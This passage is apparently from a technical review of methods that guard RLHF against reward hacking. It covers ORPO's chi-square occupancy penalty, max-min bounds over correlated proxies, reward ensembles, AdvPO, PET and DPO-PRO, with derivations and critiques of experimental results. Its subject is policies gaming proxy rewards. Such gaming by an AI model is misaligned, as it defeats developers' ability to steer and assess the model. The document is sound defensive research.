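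$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\Big(g(\pi)-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_{\text{ref}})}\Big),\qquad g(\pi)=\mathbb E_{d_\pi}[\hat z].$$

Here $g(\pi)$ is the policy's gain in learned reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. For a policy that always gives the overrated response in the example, the gain and the penalty are both about 9.95, so the guaranteed improvement is about zero, as is the actual improvement.

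Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the right-hand side, which amounts to maximising $J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. It replaces the KL divergence in the usual RLHF objective with chi-square, and compares how often two policies visit each state-action pair instead of how they act in each state.

The second change matters when small differences in action add up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee against reward hacking in every MDP. In their construction, a policy can leave a good state for a bad one, and the proxy ranks the two states in the wrong order. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step, and a second policy leaves it with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in that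 state is only 0.004, but the second policy spends a third less discounted time in the good state.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, comparing actions and comparing occupancies give the same divergence, so the only remaining change is the switch from KL to chi-square. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different divergences when developers train agents over long conversations or with tools.

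They tested ORPO in five environments. Besides the traffic simulator, these were

- a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political cost,
- a simulator of diabetes patients, where the true reward is health and the proxy is the cost of treatment,
- a grid on which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler,
- a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward.

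The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the penalty weight chosen to maximise true reward, which a developer could not do.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
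| Proxy, chi-square on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, chi-square on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, every run ended in reward hacking. Penalties on occupancies helped most in the glucose task, where penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. The evidence that chi-square penalties work better than KL penalties is weaker. In the language-model test, the gap between them was 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on state occupancy scored −10.24, better than any chi-square penalty.

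### The worst reward in the correlated set

ORPO maximises a lower bound on the true improvement, which is not the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) compute the exact worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their ambiguity set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$ under the reference policy. They fix the mean of these rewards at 0 and the variance at 1, since other values would shift and rescale every policy's worst case in the same way.

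The first step is a change of measure, because the policy's expected reward is an average over its own visits, while the conditions that define the set are averages over the reference policy's visits. With the density ratio $L(s,a)=d_\pi(s,a)/d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$, the expected reward becomes $\mathbb E_{d_{\text{ref}}}[L\,z]$, which is also an average over $d_{\text{ref}}$.

Next they attach a Lagrange multiplier to each of the three conditions, on correlation, mean and variance:

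$$\mathbb E_{d_{\text{ref}}}\big[Lz-\lambda_1 z\hat z-\lambda_2 z-\lambda_3 z^2\big]+\lambda_1\rho+\lambda_3 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $z(s,a)$ to zero gives $z=(L-\lambda_1\hat z-\lambda_2)/2\lambda_3$. The three conditions then determine the multipliers, and the worst reward is

$$z_{\text{worst}}=\rho\,\hat z-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{L-1-g\,\hat z}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}} .$$

The first term is the learned reward, shrunk because the proxy is only partly reliable. The second lowers the reward wherever the policy goes more often than the reference policy, after allowing for the part of that shift that the learned reward explains. Averaging $z_{\text{worst}}$ over the policy's visits gives the objective, which is their equation 9 with mean 0 and variance 1:

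$$\max_\pi\ \rho\,g(\pi)-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_{\text{ref}})-g(\pi)^2}.$$

The variance condition makes the set the surface of a sphere, which is not convex, so a Lagrangian solution need not be the true minimum. In this case it is, because a linear function on a sphere has only one minimum and one maximum.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that if the true reward is in the set, the policy's true improvement over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma^*$, is at least the value of this objective. The theorem requires the policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. Visiting any other pair makes the worst-case value minus infinity, as with the data-weighted ball. When $g(\pi)$ is positive, the bound rises with $\rho$, so a guarantee computed for a correlation of 0.4 also holds if the true correlation is 0.6.

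### How the exact bound differs from ORPO's

The exact worst case is never below ORPO's bound. With $\rho=0.6$ and a chi-square divergence of 1, the two compare as follows:

| Gain in learned reward, $g$ | ORPO's bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.39 |

The two bounds always cross zero at the same point, since each is positive exactly when $g(\pi)>\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Solving the max-min problem exactly therefore guarantees improvement for the same policies as ORPO's bound does, but the guaranteed gain is larger and the highest-ranked policy can change.

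With a single prompt, some policy always qualifies, however low the correlation. Raising each response's probability slightly, in proportion to its standardised score, makes $g$ equal to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With several prompts this can fail. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1 in which a better policy exists but the bound is never positive. For $\rho=0.5$ it amounts to this:

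| Prompt | Response | Share of reference output | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A | bad | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | only one | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the good response to prompt A raises the true reward by 0.67, but the exact worst case is a loss of 0.33 because the learned reward's low score for prompt B reduces the correlation.

In RLHF that score should not count, because preference comparisons do not determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards. The definition of $\rho$ subtracts only one overall mean, so the correlation depends on these arbitrary constants. Subtracting each prompt's own mean from both rewards removes this dependence without changing any policy's gain. In the example, the correlation then rises from 0.5 to 1, and the guaranteed gain rises from −0.33 to the full 0.67.

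### Restricting the set to known features

The full set allows implausible rewards, such as one that gives a single rare state a very low value and its neighbours ordinary values. Liu, Sun and Zheng also give a version for rewards of the form $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown non-negative weights $\theta$. In the traffic simulator, the features are speed, acceleration and the gap between cars.

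This linear max-min method is less conservative because the adversary can change only the weights. Changing a weight to lower the reward in a rare state also changes the rewards in common states, where the correlation condition applies. With three features, the conditions on correlation, mean and variance leave the adversary very little freedom.

Because the weights must be non-negative, there is no general formula for the worst case. The researchers first transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally scaled under the reference policy, then solve for the multipliers numerically. The transformation mixes the features, so keeping the new weights non-negative is not quite the same as keeping the original ones non-negative.

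Designers can also use the worst-case weights to see which part of a reward is most exposed. In the pandemic simulator, the level of lockdown had the largest weight for all four trained policies.

### Experiments with the max-min methods

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies in the same five environments. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, the true reward came from one with 8 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. They compared their methods with ORPO and a variant of ORPO with a better-trained density-ratio estimator. They chose $\rho$ separately for each environment, based on the worst-case value it produced.

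True and proxy rewards in the table are in their original units. Worst-case values are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The reference policy's worst-case value is 0 because every reward in the set has mean 0 under that policy.

| Environment | Reward | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better estimator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | true | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
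| | proxy | 1,474 | 1,543 | 1,501 | 1,547 | 1,522 |
| | worst case | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | true | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| | proxy | −12.0 | −10.6 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −5.9 |
| | worst case | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | true (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| | proxy | −118 | −68 | −60 | −66 | – |
| | worst case | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
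| Tomato | true | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| | proxy | 6.37 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| | worst case | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | true | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |
| | proxy | −0.29 | −0.23 | – | −0.21 | – |
| | worst case | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min training had the best worst-case value in every task except the tomato task. On the true reward, it did better than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose tasks and worse in the other three. ORPO's true reward in the pandemic task was lower than the reference policy's, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

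For the language model, the researchers also tested a reward ensemble, which averaged the scores of five 70-million-parameter reward models trained from different random seeds. The ensemble had the highest proxy reward of all the methods, at −0.17, but its true reward of 16.12 was below those of ORPO and max-min training. Its worst-case value was also lower than that of max-min training.

### What the density-ratio estimator contributed

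In large environments nobody can compute $L(s,a)$ directly. Both papers estimate it with a classifier that learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's, by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{d_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{f(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-f(s,a)})\big].$$

The best possible $f$ is $\log L$, so $e^f$ estimates the density ratio. The average of $e^f-1$ over the policy's visits then estimates the chi-square divergence. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. The language model does not need a classifier, because both policies can compute the probability of any response.

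A classifier that guesses at random has a loss of $2\log 2$, about 1.39. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that in the original ORPO code, the classifier's loss in the traffic simulator stayed near 1.4 throughout training, so the penalty was probably far from the one in the theory. They increased the classifier's training to 200 passes over the data per policy update, which brought the loss below 0.2.

Better estimation improved ORPO's worst-case value in all four environments that use a classifier. It accounted for about 70% of the gap between ORPO and max-min training in the glucose task, about 30% in traffic and about 15% in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, it was enough for ORPO to overtake max-min training. The true reward rose in two environments and fell in the other two. Computing time also increased, from about 7 hours to 37 for glucose training.

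The researchers prove that, apart from an approximation term, the error of the estimated ratio shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving this part of the error therefore takes about 16 times as many samples.

### Problems with the worst-case scores

Every max-min policy in the table has a negative worst-case value, while the reference policy has a value of 0. Max-min training is meant to maximise this value, so keeping the reference policy would have scored better on it in every environment. Training evidently did not find the optimum, and Theorem 1 does not rule out reward hacking by any of these policies, although all of them raised the true reward.

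The linear method obtained positive guarantees of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task against an adversary limited to the proxy's features. The guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary used the features of the true reward.

The scores also leave out visits to state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the true worst case is minus infinity. In traffic, ORPO made 0.04% of its visits to such pairs and max-min training made none, so the omission makes ORPO look better by comparison. In the tomato task, every method visited some of these unseen pairs, so the scores overstate how well all of them do in the worst case. Max-min training visited them least, but for it to score above the better-trained ORPO, an unseen pair would have to be worth about −13,000 standard deviations. The classifier flagged no unseen pairs in the pandemic and glucose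 tasks, but the researchers suspect it may have missed them.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in any reward with unit variance under the reference policy to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For the language model, the scores for max-min training imply that $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 1, yet the paper reports a standardised gain in true reward of 5.4. Either the estimate of chi-square is too low or the paper divided the true reward by something other than its standard deviation. The glucose results have the same problem.

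Max-min training optimises the worst-case value, and ORPO does not. The researchers also measured this value at the same $\rho$ they used in training, so a good score shows that the optimiser works better than the alternatives on its own objective. In a less circular test, on the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 random feature weightings at each of several correlation levels and averaged each policy's reward over them. Max-min training had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, but these rewards still came from the correlated family that the method assumes. The true reward is the only measure chosen without reference to that family, and on it max-min training beat the original ORPO in two of the five environments.

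## Building the ambiguity set from reward models

Nobody can directly measure how well a learned reward correlates with the true one, so for language models, researchers more often build the ambiguity set from reward models themselves. They train several models and see where the scores disagree, or they examine one model to find which features of a response its training comparisons tested.

### Combining the scores of an ensemble

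Coste and colleagues made the first study of reward ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation. If $k$ reward models give a response the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$, their three rules for combining them are

- the mean, $\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i$,
- the minimum, $\min_i R_i$,
- the mean less a multiple of the variance, $\bar R-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2$.

Averaging the members' scores offers limited protection, because one member that badly overrates a response can raise the mean. Taking the minimum protects the policy if, for each response, at least one member does not overrate it. The minimum score then never exceeds the true reward, so a policy's average minimum score never exceeds its true value. The variance rule lowers a response's score when the members disagree about it.

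Taking the minimum separately for each response makes the ambiguity set rectangular. Suppose one reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 0, and another does the reverse. The minimum is 0 for both responses, so every policy has a value of 0. But if either model is right about both responses, a policy that chooses A and B with equal probability has a value of 1.

The members also have to share a scale. Preference comparisons do not determine the constant added to a reward, so one member may score everything 3 points higher than the rest. Its score is then almost never the lowest, so even when it gives a response an unusually low score, the minimum rarely changes.

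Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data from 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved about 30% more gold reward than single reward models did on average. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the gain was about 75%. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence. With clean labels, none of the ensemble rules led to overoptimisation. With noisy labels, the mean did, but the minimum and the variance rule did not.

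Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2. The gains from ensembles persisted when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy and when the researchers varied the amount of training data.

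### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases of the corrected reward $-\beta'\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/\beta'}]$. For an ensemble, the expectation is an average over the members, and the adversary incurs a penalty for shifting weight towards members with low scores. If $\beta'$ is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta'$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta')$.

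Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1.

| $\beta'$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −78.6 |

At $\beta'=1$, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. The exact formula always stays between the minimum and the mean. The variance rule falls below every model's score once $\beta'$ is less than a third, because it treats the scores as normal, and a normal distribution has no lowest value. (The table divides by 9 to estimate the variance, as Hahami and colleagues do. Coste and colleagues would divide by 10, which gives −1.48 at $\beta'=0.25$.)

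The variance rule also penalises high scores. If eight models score a response 2 and two score it 5, the rule gives −0.6 at $\beta'=0.25$, although no model scores the response below 2. The exact formula gives 2.06. If all ten models score it 2, the variance rule gives 2, so raising two of the scores to 5 lowers the result.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta'$ to the weight of the policy's KL penalty by default, which leaves one fewer parameter to tune. This default would have greatly changed $\lambda$ in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. Their best $\lambda$ for best-of-$n$ was 0.5, equivalent to $\beta'=1$, but the KL weight of 0.01 they used with PPO would give $\lambda=50$, the last row of the table. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for an ensemble whose spread does not match its real errors.

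They still recommend the variance rule for ensembles of three to ten members, because so few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution. The variance estimate is itself uncertain, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. The exact formula gives values that are too high on average in small ensembles. If one reward model in five would give a response a low score, a random ensemble of five has a 33% chance of including none of those models. No rule can correct an error that every member shares.

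### Ensembles of policies

An ensemble can do without separate reward models. In PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into disjoint parts and train one policy on each part with a cautious version of DPO. The log ratio between each policy and the reference policy serves as a reward estimate. For each prompt, they subtract the estimate's average over responses from the other parts of the data, which puts the members on a common scale. They then take the lowest estimate for each response. With $\zeta_\ell(x)$ as the adjustment for member $\ell$, the resulting policy is

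$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\min_\ell\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)} .$$

The combined policy makes a response likely only if every member does. Suppose two members, neither of which needs adjustment, give response A probabilities of 60% and 20%, and response B probabilities of 40% and 80%. The minimum is 20% for A and 40% for B. Rescaling these to sum to one gives A a probability of one-third and B two-thirds.

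Summing the minima over all possible responses is infeasible, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, it accepts 60% of draws. The more the members disagree, the more draws it needs, so Barla and colleagues also offer an approximation that combines the members token by token. PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well with one with 34 billion.

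If the members train on disjoint data, a wrong label affects only one of them, but each learns from fewer comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because smaller training sets produced worse reward models.

### Mixing the learned reward with the worst case

A policy that maximises only its worst-case value may be mediocre under every reward in the set. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, make this objection and add that the result depends heavily on modelling the set precisely, which is hard for language models. They instead maximise a weighted average,

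$$\omega\,J_{\hat r}(\pi)+(1-\omega)\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J_r(\pi),$$

with the usual KL penalty. Expected reward is linear in the reward, so this average is itself a worst-case value. Its ambiguity set contains the rewards $\omega\hat r+(1-\omega)r$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal R$. With $\omega=0.4$, every reward in the original set moves 40% of the way towards the learned one. The mixing weight therefore sets the radius, and the regret bound applies only if the true reward lies in the smaller set.

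Their ensemble is one language model with five scoring heads, which takes much less compute than five separate models. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. They first train an ordinary reward model on comparisons, then train the heads with a squared-error loss that keeps their scores on a common scale. For each response, the learned reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the worst case is the lowest score.

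Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher with $\omega=0.4$ than with the learned reward alone, and 1.40% higher with $\omega=0.6$. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%. Between steps 200 and 800, training on the learned reward alone lowered accuracy on some tasks, including a set of school mathematics problems. The benchmarks have correct answers and do not measure human preference, so they give only indirect evidence about overoptimisation.

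Training on the lowest of the five scores did better than training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the mean of the heads' scores gave results between the two, and these also tended to decline late in training.

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers. Accuracy fell most with a single random score, less with the lowest of five and least with a constant score. They take this as support for using the lowest score when a reward model faces unfamiliar responses. A simpler explanation is that the lowest of five random scores varies less than a single one. If the scores are standard normal, the lowest of five has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score. The mean of five has a standard deviation of 0.45, so if this explanation is right, accuracy would have fallen less with the mean than with the lowest score.

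### An ellipsoid in the last layer

An ensemble of separate models takes up memory that could hold one larger reward model. Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) propose in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, needs only one. Most of a reward model turns the prompt and response into an embedding $e(x,y)$, a long list of numbers. The last layer multiplies the embedding by a vector of weights $\hat\phi$ to get the score. Zhang and colleagues argue that embeddings generalise well because they come from pretraining on a great deal of text, while the weights depend entirely on the comparisons. Their adversary can therefore change only the weights, within the ellipsoid

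$$\sqrt{(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)}\le b,\qquad M=cI+\sum_{(x,y)\in\text{data}}e(x,y)\,e(x,y)^\top ,$$

where $b$ is the radius and $c$ is a small constant. The proof that this ellipsoid captures the uncertainty assumes an infinitely wide network.

The inner minimum has a formula. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The policy's worst-case lead over the reference responses is

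$$\hat\phi^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

and the worst weights are $\hat\phi-bM^{-1}g/\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. The penalty has the same form as the one that Zhu and colleagues derived for linear rewards. It adds little cost in training, because $M^{-1}$ can be calculated in advance.

AdvPO's set is coupled because changing the weights moves every score. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is less conservative than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. For example, let $b=1$ and $M=100I$, and let a policy choose evenly between responses with embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$. The separate penalty is 0.5 for each response. The average embedding is $(3,0)$, so the coupled penalty is 0.3, because no single change in the second weight can lower both scores. If the reference responses also average $(3,0)$, the coupled penalty is zero.

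The matrix $M$ can make the set too narrow because it adds up the embeddings of individual responses, whereas comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If annotators always compared two long answers, $M$ would record plenty of data on length even though no comparison had tested it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by building their matrix from the differences.

In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter learned one, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards grew. The variance across three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well, especially in summarisation, and using five models did not help. PPO overoptimised on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed closer to the initial policy.

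The researchers then trained reward models on human comparisons and had GPT-4 and human annotators judge the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of AdvPO's responses that were judged better or worse than the opponent's; the rest were ties. Anthropic HH is a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and TL;DR is a dataset of posts to summarise.

| Opponent | HH, better | HH, worse | TL;DR, better | TL;DR, worse |
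|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |
| AdvPO's uncertainty, penalised per response | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |

AdvPO beat every method it was compared with, but the reference responses account for much of its lead in summarisation. It led ordinary PPO by 57 points there and PPO with reference responses by only 16, so the 16-point lead is the better measure of what the ellipsoid adds. For a fixed learned reward, subtracting the score of the reference responses does not change which policy is best, so in PPO it can help only by making training easier.

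### Training the reward model as the adversary

AdvPO's adversary leaves the embeddings alone. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) lets the adversary change the whole reward model. The method comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, and it starts from the same kind of max-min problem as RPO. PET drops the KL penalty and considers only best-of-$n$ policies. With $\pi_r^n$ as the best-of-$n$ policy that selects by $r$, PET solves

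$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{\eta\big[J_r(\pi_r^n)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the loss on the comparisons and $\eta$, set to 0.1, is the weight on pessimism. There is no search over policies, because no best-of-$n$ policy earns more under $r$ than the one that selects by $r$ itself.

Each training iteration samples 64 responses from the initial policy for each prompt in a batch and selects the one that the current reward model scores highest. A gradient step then lowers that response's score relative to a reference response, while the loss on the comparisons keeps the reward model consistent with the data. After this fine-tuning, PPO trains a policy on the new reward without a KL penalty.

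Xu and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR summaries with models of 1 billion parameters. Another language model compared the summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries (%) | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe overoptimisation, but the PET model did not. A policy can evidently move far from the reference policy and still write good summaries. But ordinary PPO with the penalty did almost as well, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. PET helped best-of-$n$ sampling more, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples.

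On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET with PPO scored 98.3, DPO 95.0 and KL-penalised PPO 91.8. The score measures only how positive the text is, so a policy trained without a KL penalty could become less fluent without its score falling.

The theory only partly applies to the PPO result. Xu and colleagues bound how far the best-of-$n$ policy can fall short of any other best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of only 3.2 from the policy it samples from, whereas the PPO policy reached 114. The reward model was therefore never trained against a policy as far from the data as the final one.

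PET also optimises a policy against a single pessimistic reward, under which a robust policy can tie with policies that are not robust. RPO prevents such ties with a KL penalty that makes the optimal policy unique, but PET omits this penalty.

### Sets on preference probabilities

In reward sets like these, the adversary has the most freedom on responses unlike the training data. Label noise is a separate problem, because annotators may misjudge even the pairs they see. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that collecting more data will not remove this noise, since people are inconsistent and language models used as judges make errors. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change the preference probability for each pair but not the prompts or responses.

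Let $q$ be the estimated probability that annotators prefer the first response. The adversary may choose any $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho ,$$

which is a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$. The worst case is $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if the policy favours the first response and $q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if it favours the second, cut off at 0 and 1. With $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.7$, a policy that favours the first response learns from a preference of 55.5% instead of 70%. The best reward gap for that pair falls from 0.85 to 0.22.

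If the range of possible $p$ includes 50%, the best gap is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. For $\rho=0.1$, this happens whenever $q$ is between 35% and 65%. When $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the range shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. The method therefore needs graded labels, either from several annotators or from a model that outputs probabilities. A single vote per pair gives no protection unless the developers first soften the labels.

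Kim and colleagues trained a Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback. They took the true preferences from a 7-billion-parameter reward model and mixed in a share $\alpha$ of reversed preferences. The table shows the percentage of cases in which that reward model scored the policy's answer above the preferred response in the data. DrDPO is an earlier robust variant whose adversary can also change how common each prompt and response is.

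| Reversed share | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 0.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

The paper's text reports DPO-PRO ahead at every noise level, but at 0.3 it was behind both alternatives. At 0.6, 60% of each preference is reversed, so a response that everyone prefers appears to win only 40% of the time, and every label points the wrong way. All the probabilities then lie between 40% and 60%, where DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ does best by learning nothing. It therefore won at 0.6 by ignoring misleading data, which is useful, but the test does not show that it can extract a weak signal from noise.

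A second experiment used a language model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with noise, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noise is unlikely to have improved the training labels, so the comparison probably has a large random error.

DPO-PRO still assumes that preferences come from an underlying reward. Groups of people can have cyclic preferences, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no reward can represent. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) work directly with the table of preference probabilities for every pair of responses. They look for the policy with the highest win rate against the strongest competing policy, under the least favourable table in the ambiguity set. The ambiguity set is coupled because it limits the KL divergence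 from the estimated table summed over all pairs.

The adversary can use its budget where preferences are closest. Turning a 52% preference into a tie uses 0.0008 units of the budget, while turning an 80% preference into a tie uses 0.22. A policy that relies on many narrow preferences is therefore more vulnerable than one that relies on a few clear ones.

The inner minimum is hard to compute because the competing policy and the table change together. When the competing policy is the best one for a given table, the objective is concave in the table, and minimising a concave function is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed limit on changes to the table with a weighted penalty. Their algorithm updates the policy, the competing policy, the table and the penalty weight at once. They prove that, for a finite list of responses, it approaches the robust solution to within an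 error that depends on the lowest allowed penalty weight and on how close the probabilities may come to 0 or 1.

In 60 artificial games with three responses each, the robust policy closed 91% to 97% of the gap between the ordinary policy's worst case and the best possible worst case when the training and test sets had the same radius. In a more realistic test, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to write summaries using one model's preferences, and three other language models judged the results. Each judge compared the robust and ordinary policies at two training radii. The robust policy won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of these six cases, and 49.2% in the sixth. The judges had taken no part in training, so the test measures protection against a change of judge. The summarisation runs used a sampled version of the algorithm, which the proof does not cover.

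DPO-PRO and robust Nash alignment both guard against noisy labels, and robust Nash alignment also guards against mixed or shifting preferences. Neither is designed to guard against errors from extrapolating beyond the data. DPO-PRO's adversary changes preferences only for pairs in the data. The adversary in robust Nash alignment can change preferences between new responses, but its budget does not grow where comparisons are sparse.

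### Intervals from comparison counts

Robust DPO ties the size of the set to the amount of data. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put an interval of half-width $\kappa(x,y)$ around each reward, despite the resemblance in name to methods that change preference probabilities. The worst reward in the set is $\hat r-\kappa$, so the robust policy is

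$$\pi_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta} .$$

Developers can apply this correction to a finished DPO policy without retraining it.

The method computes the half-widths from a graph whose nodes are responses to the same prompt and whose edges are weighted by the number of comparisons between two responses. Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C once. The half-widths are then 0.34 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.67 for C, in units of the method's confidence radius. If the radius is 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the correction divides the odds of C against A by about 26.

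The intervals therefore account for sparse comparisons and for random label noise, which more comparisons would average out. They do not account for a consistent bias among annotators, because 100 biased comparisons narrow an interval as much as 100 unbiased ones. The method also needs chains of comparisons that connect all the responses to a prompt. A new response has not been compared with any other, so it gets no finite interval. Covering new responses requires a way to relate them to those already compared, such as AdvPO's embeddings.

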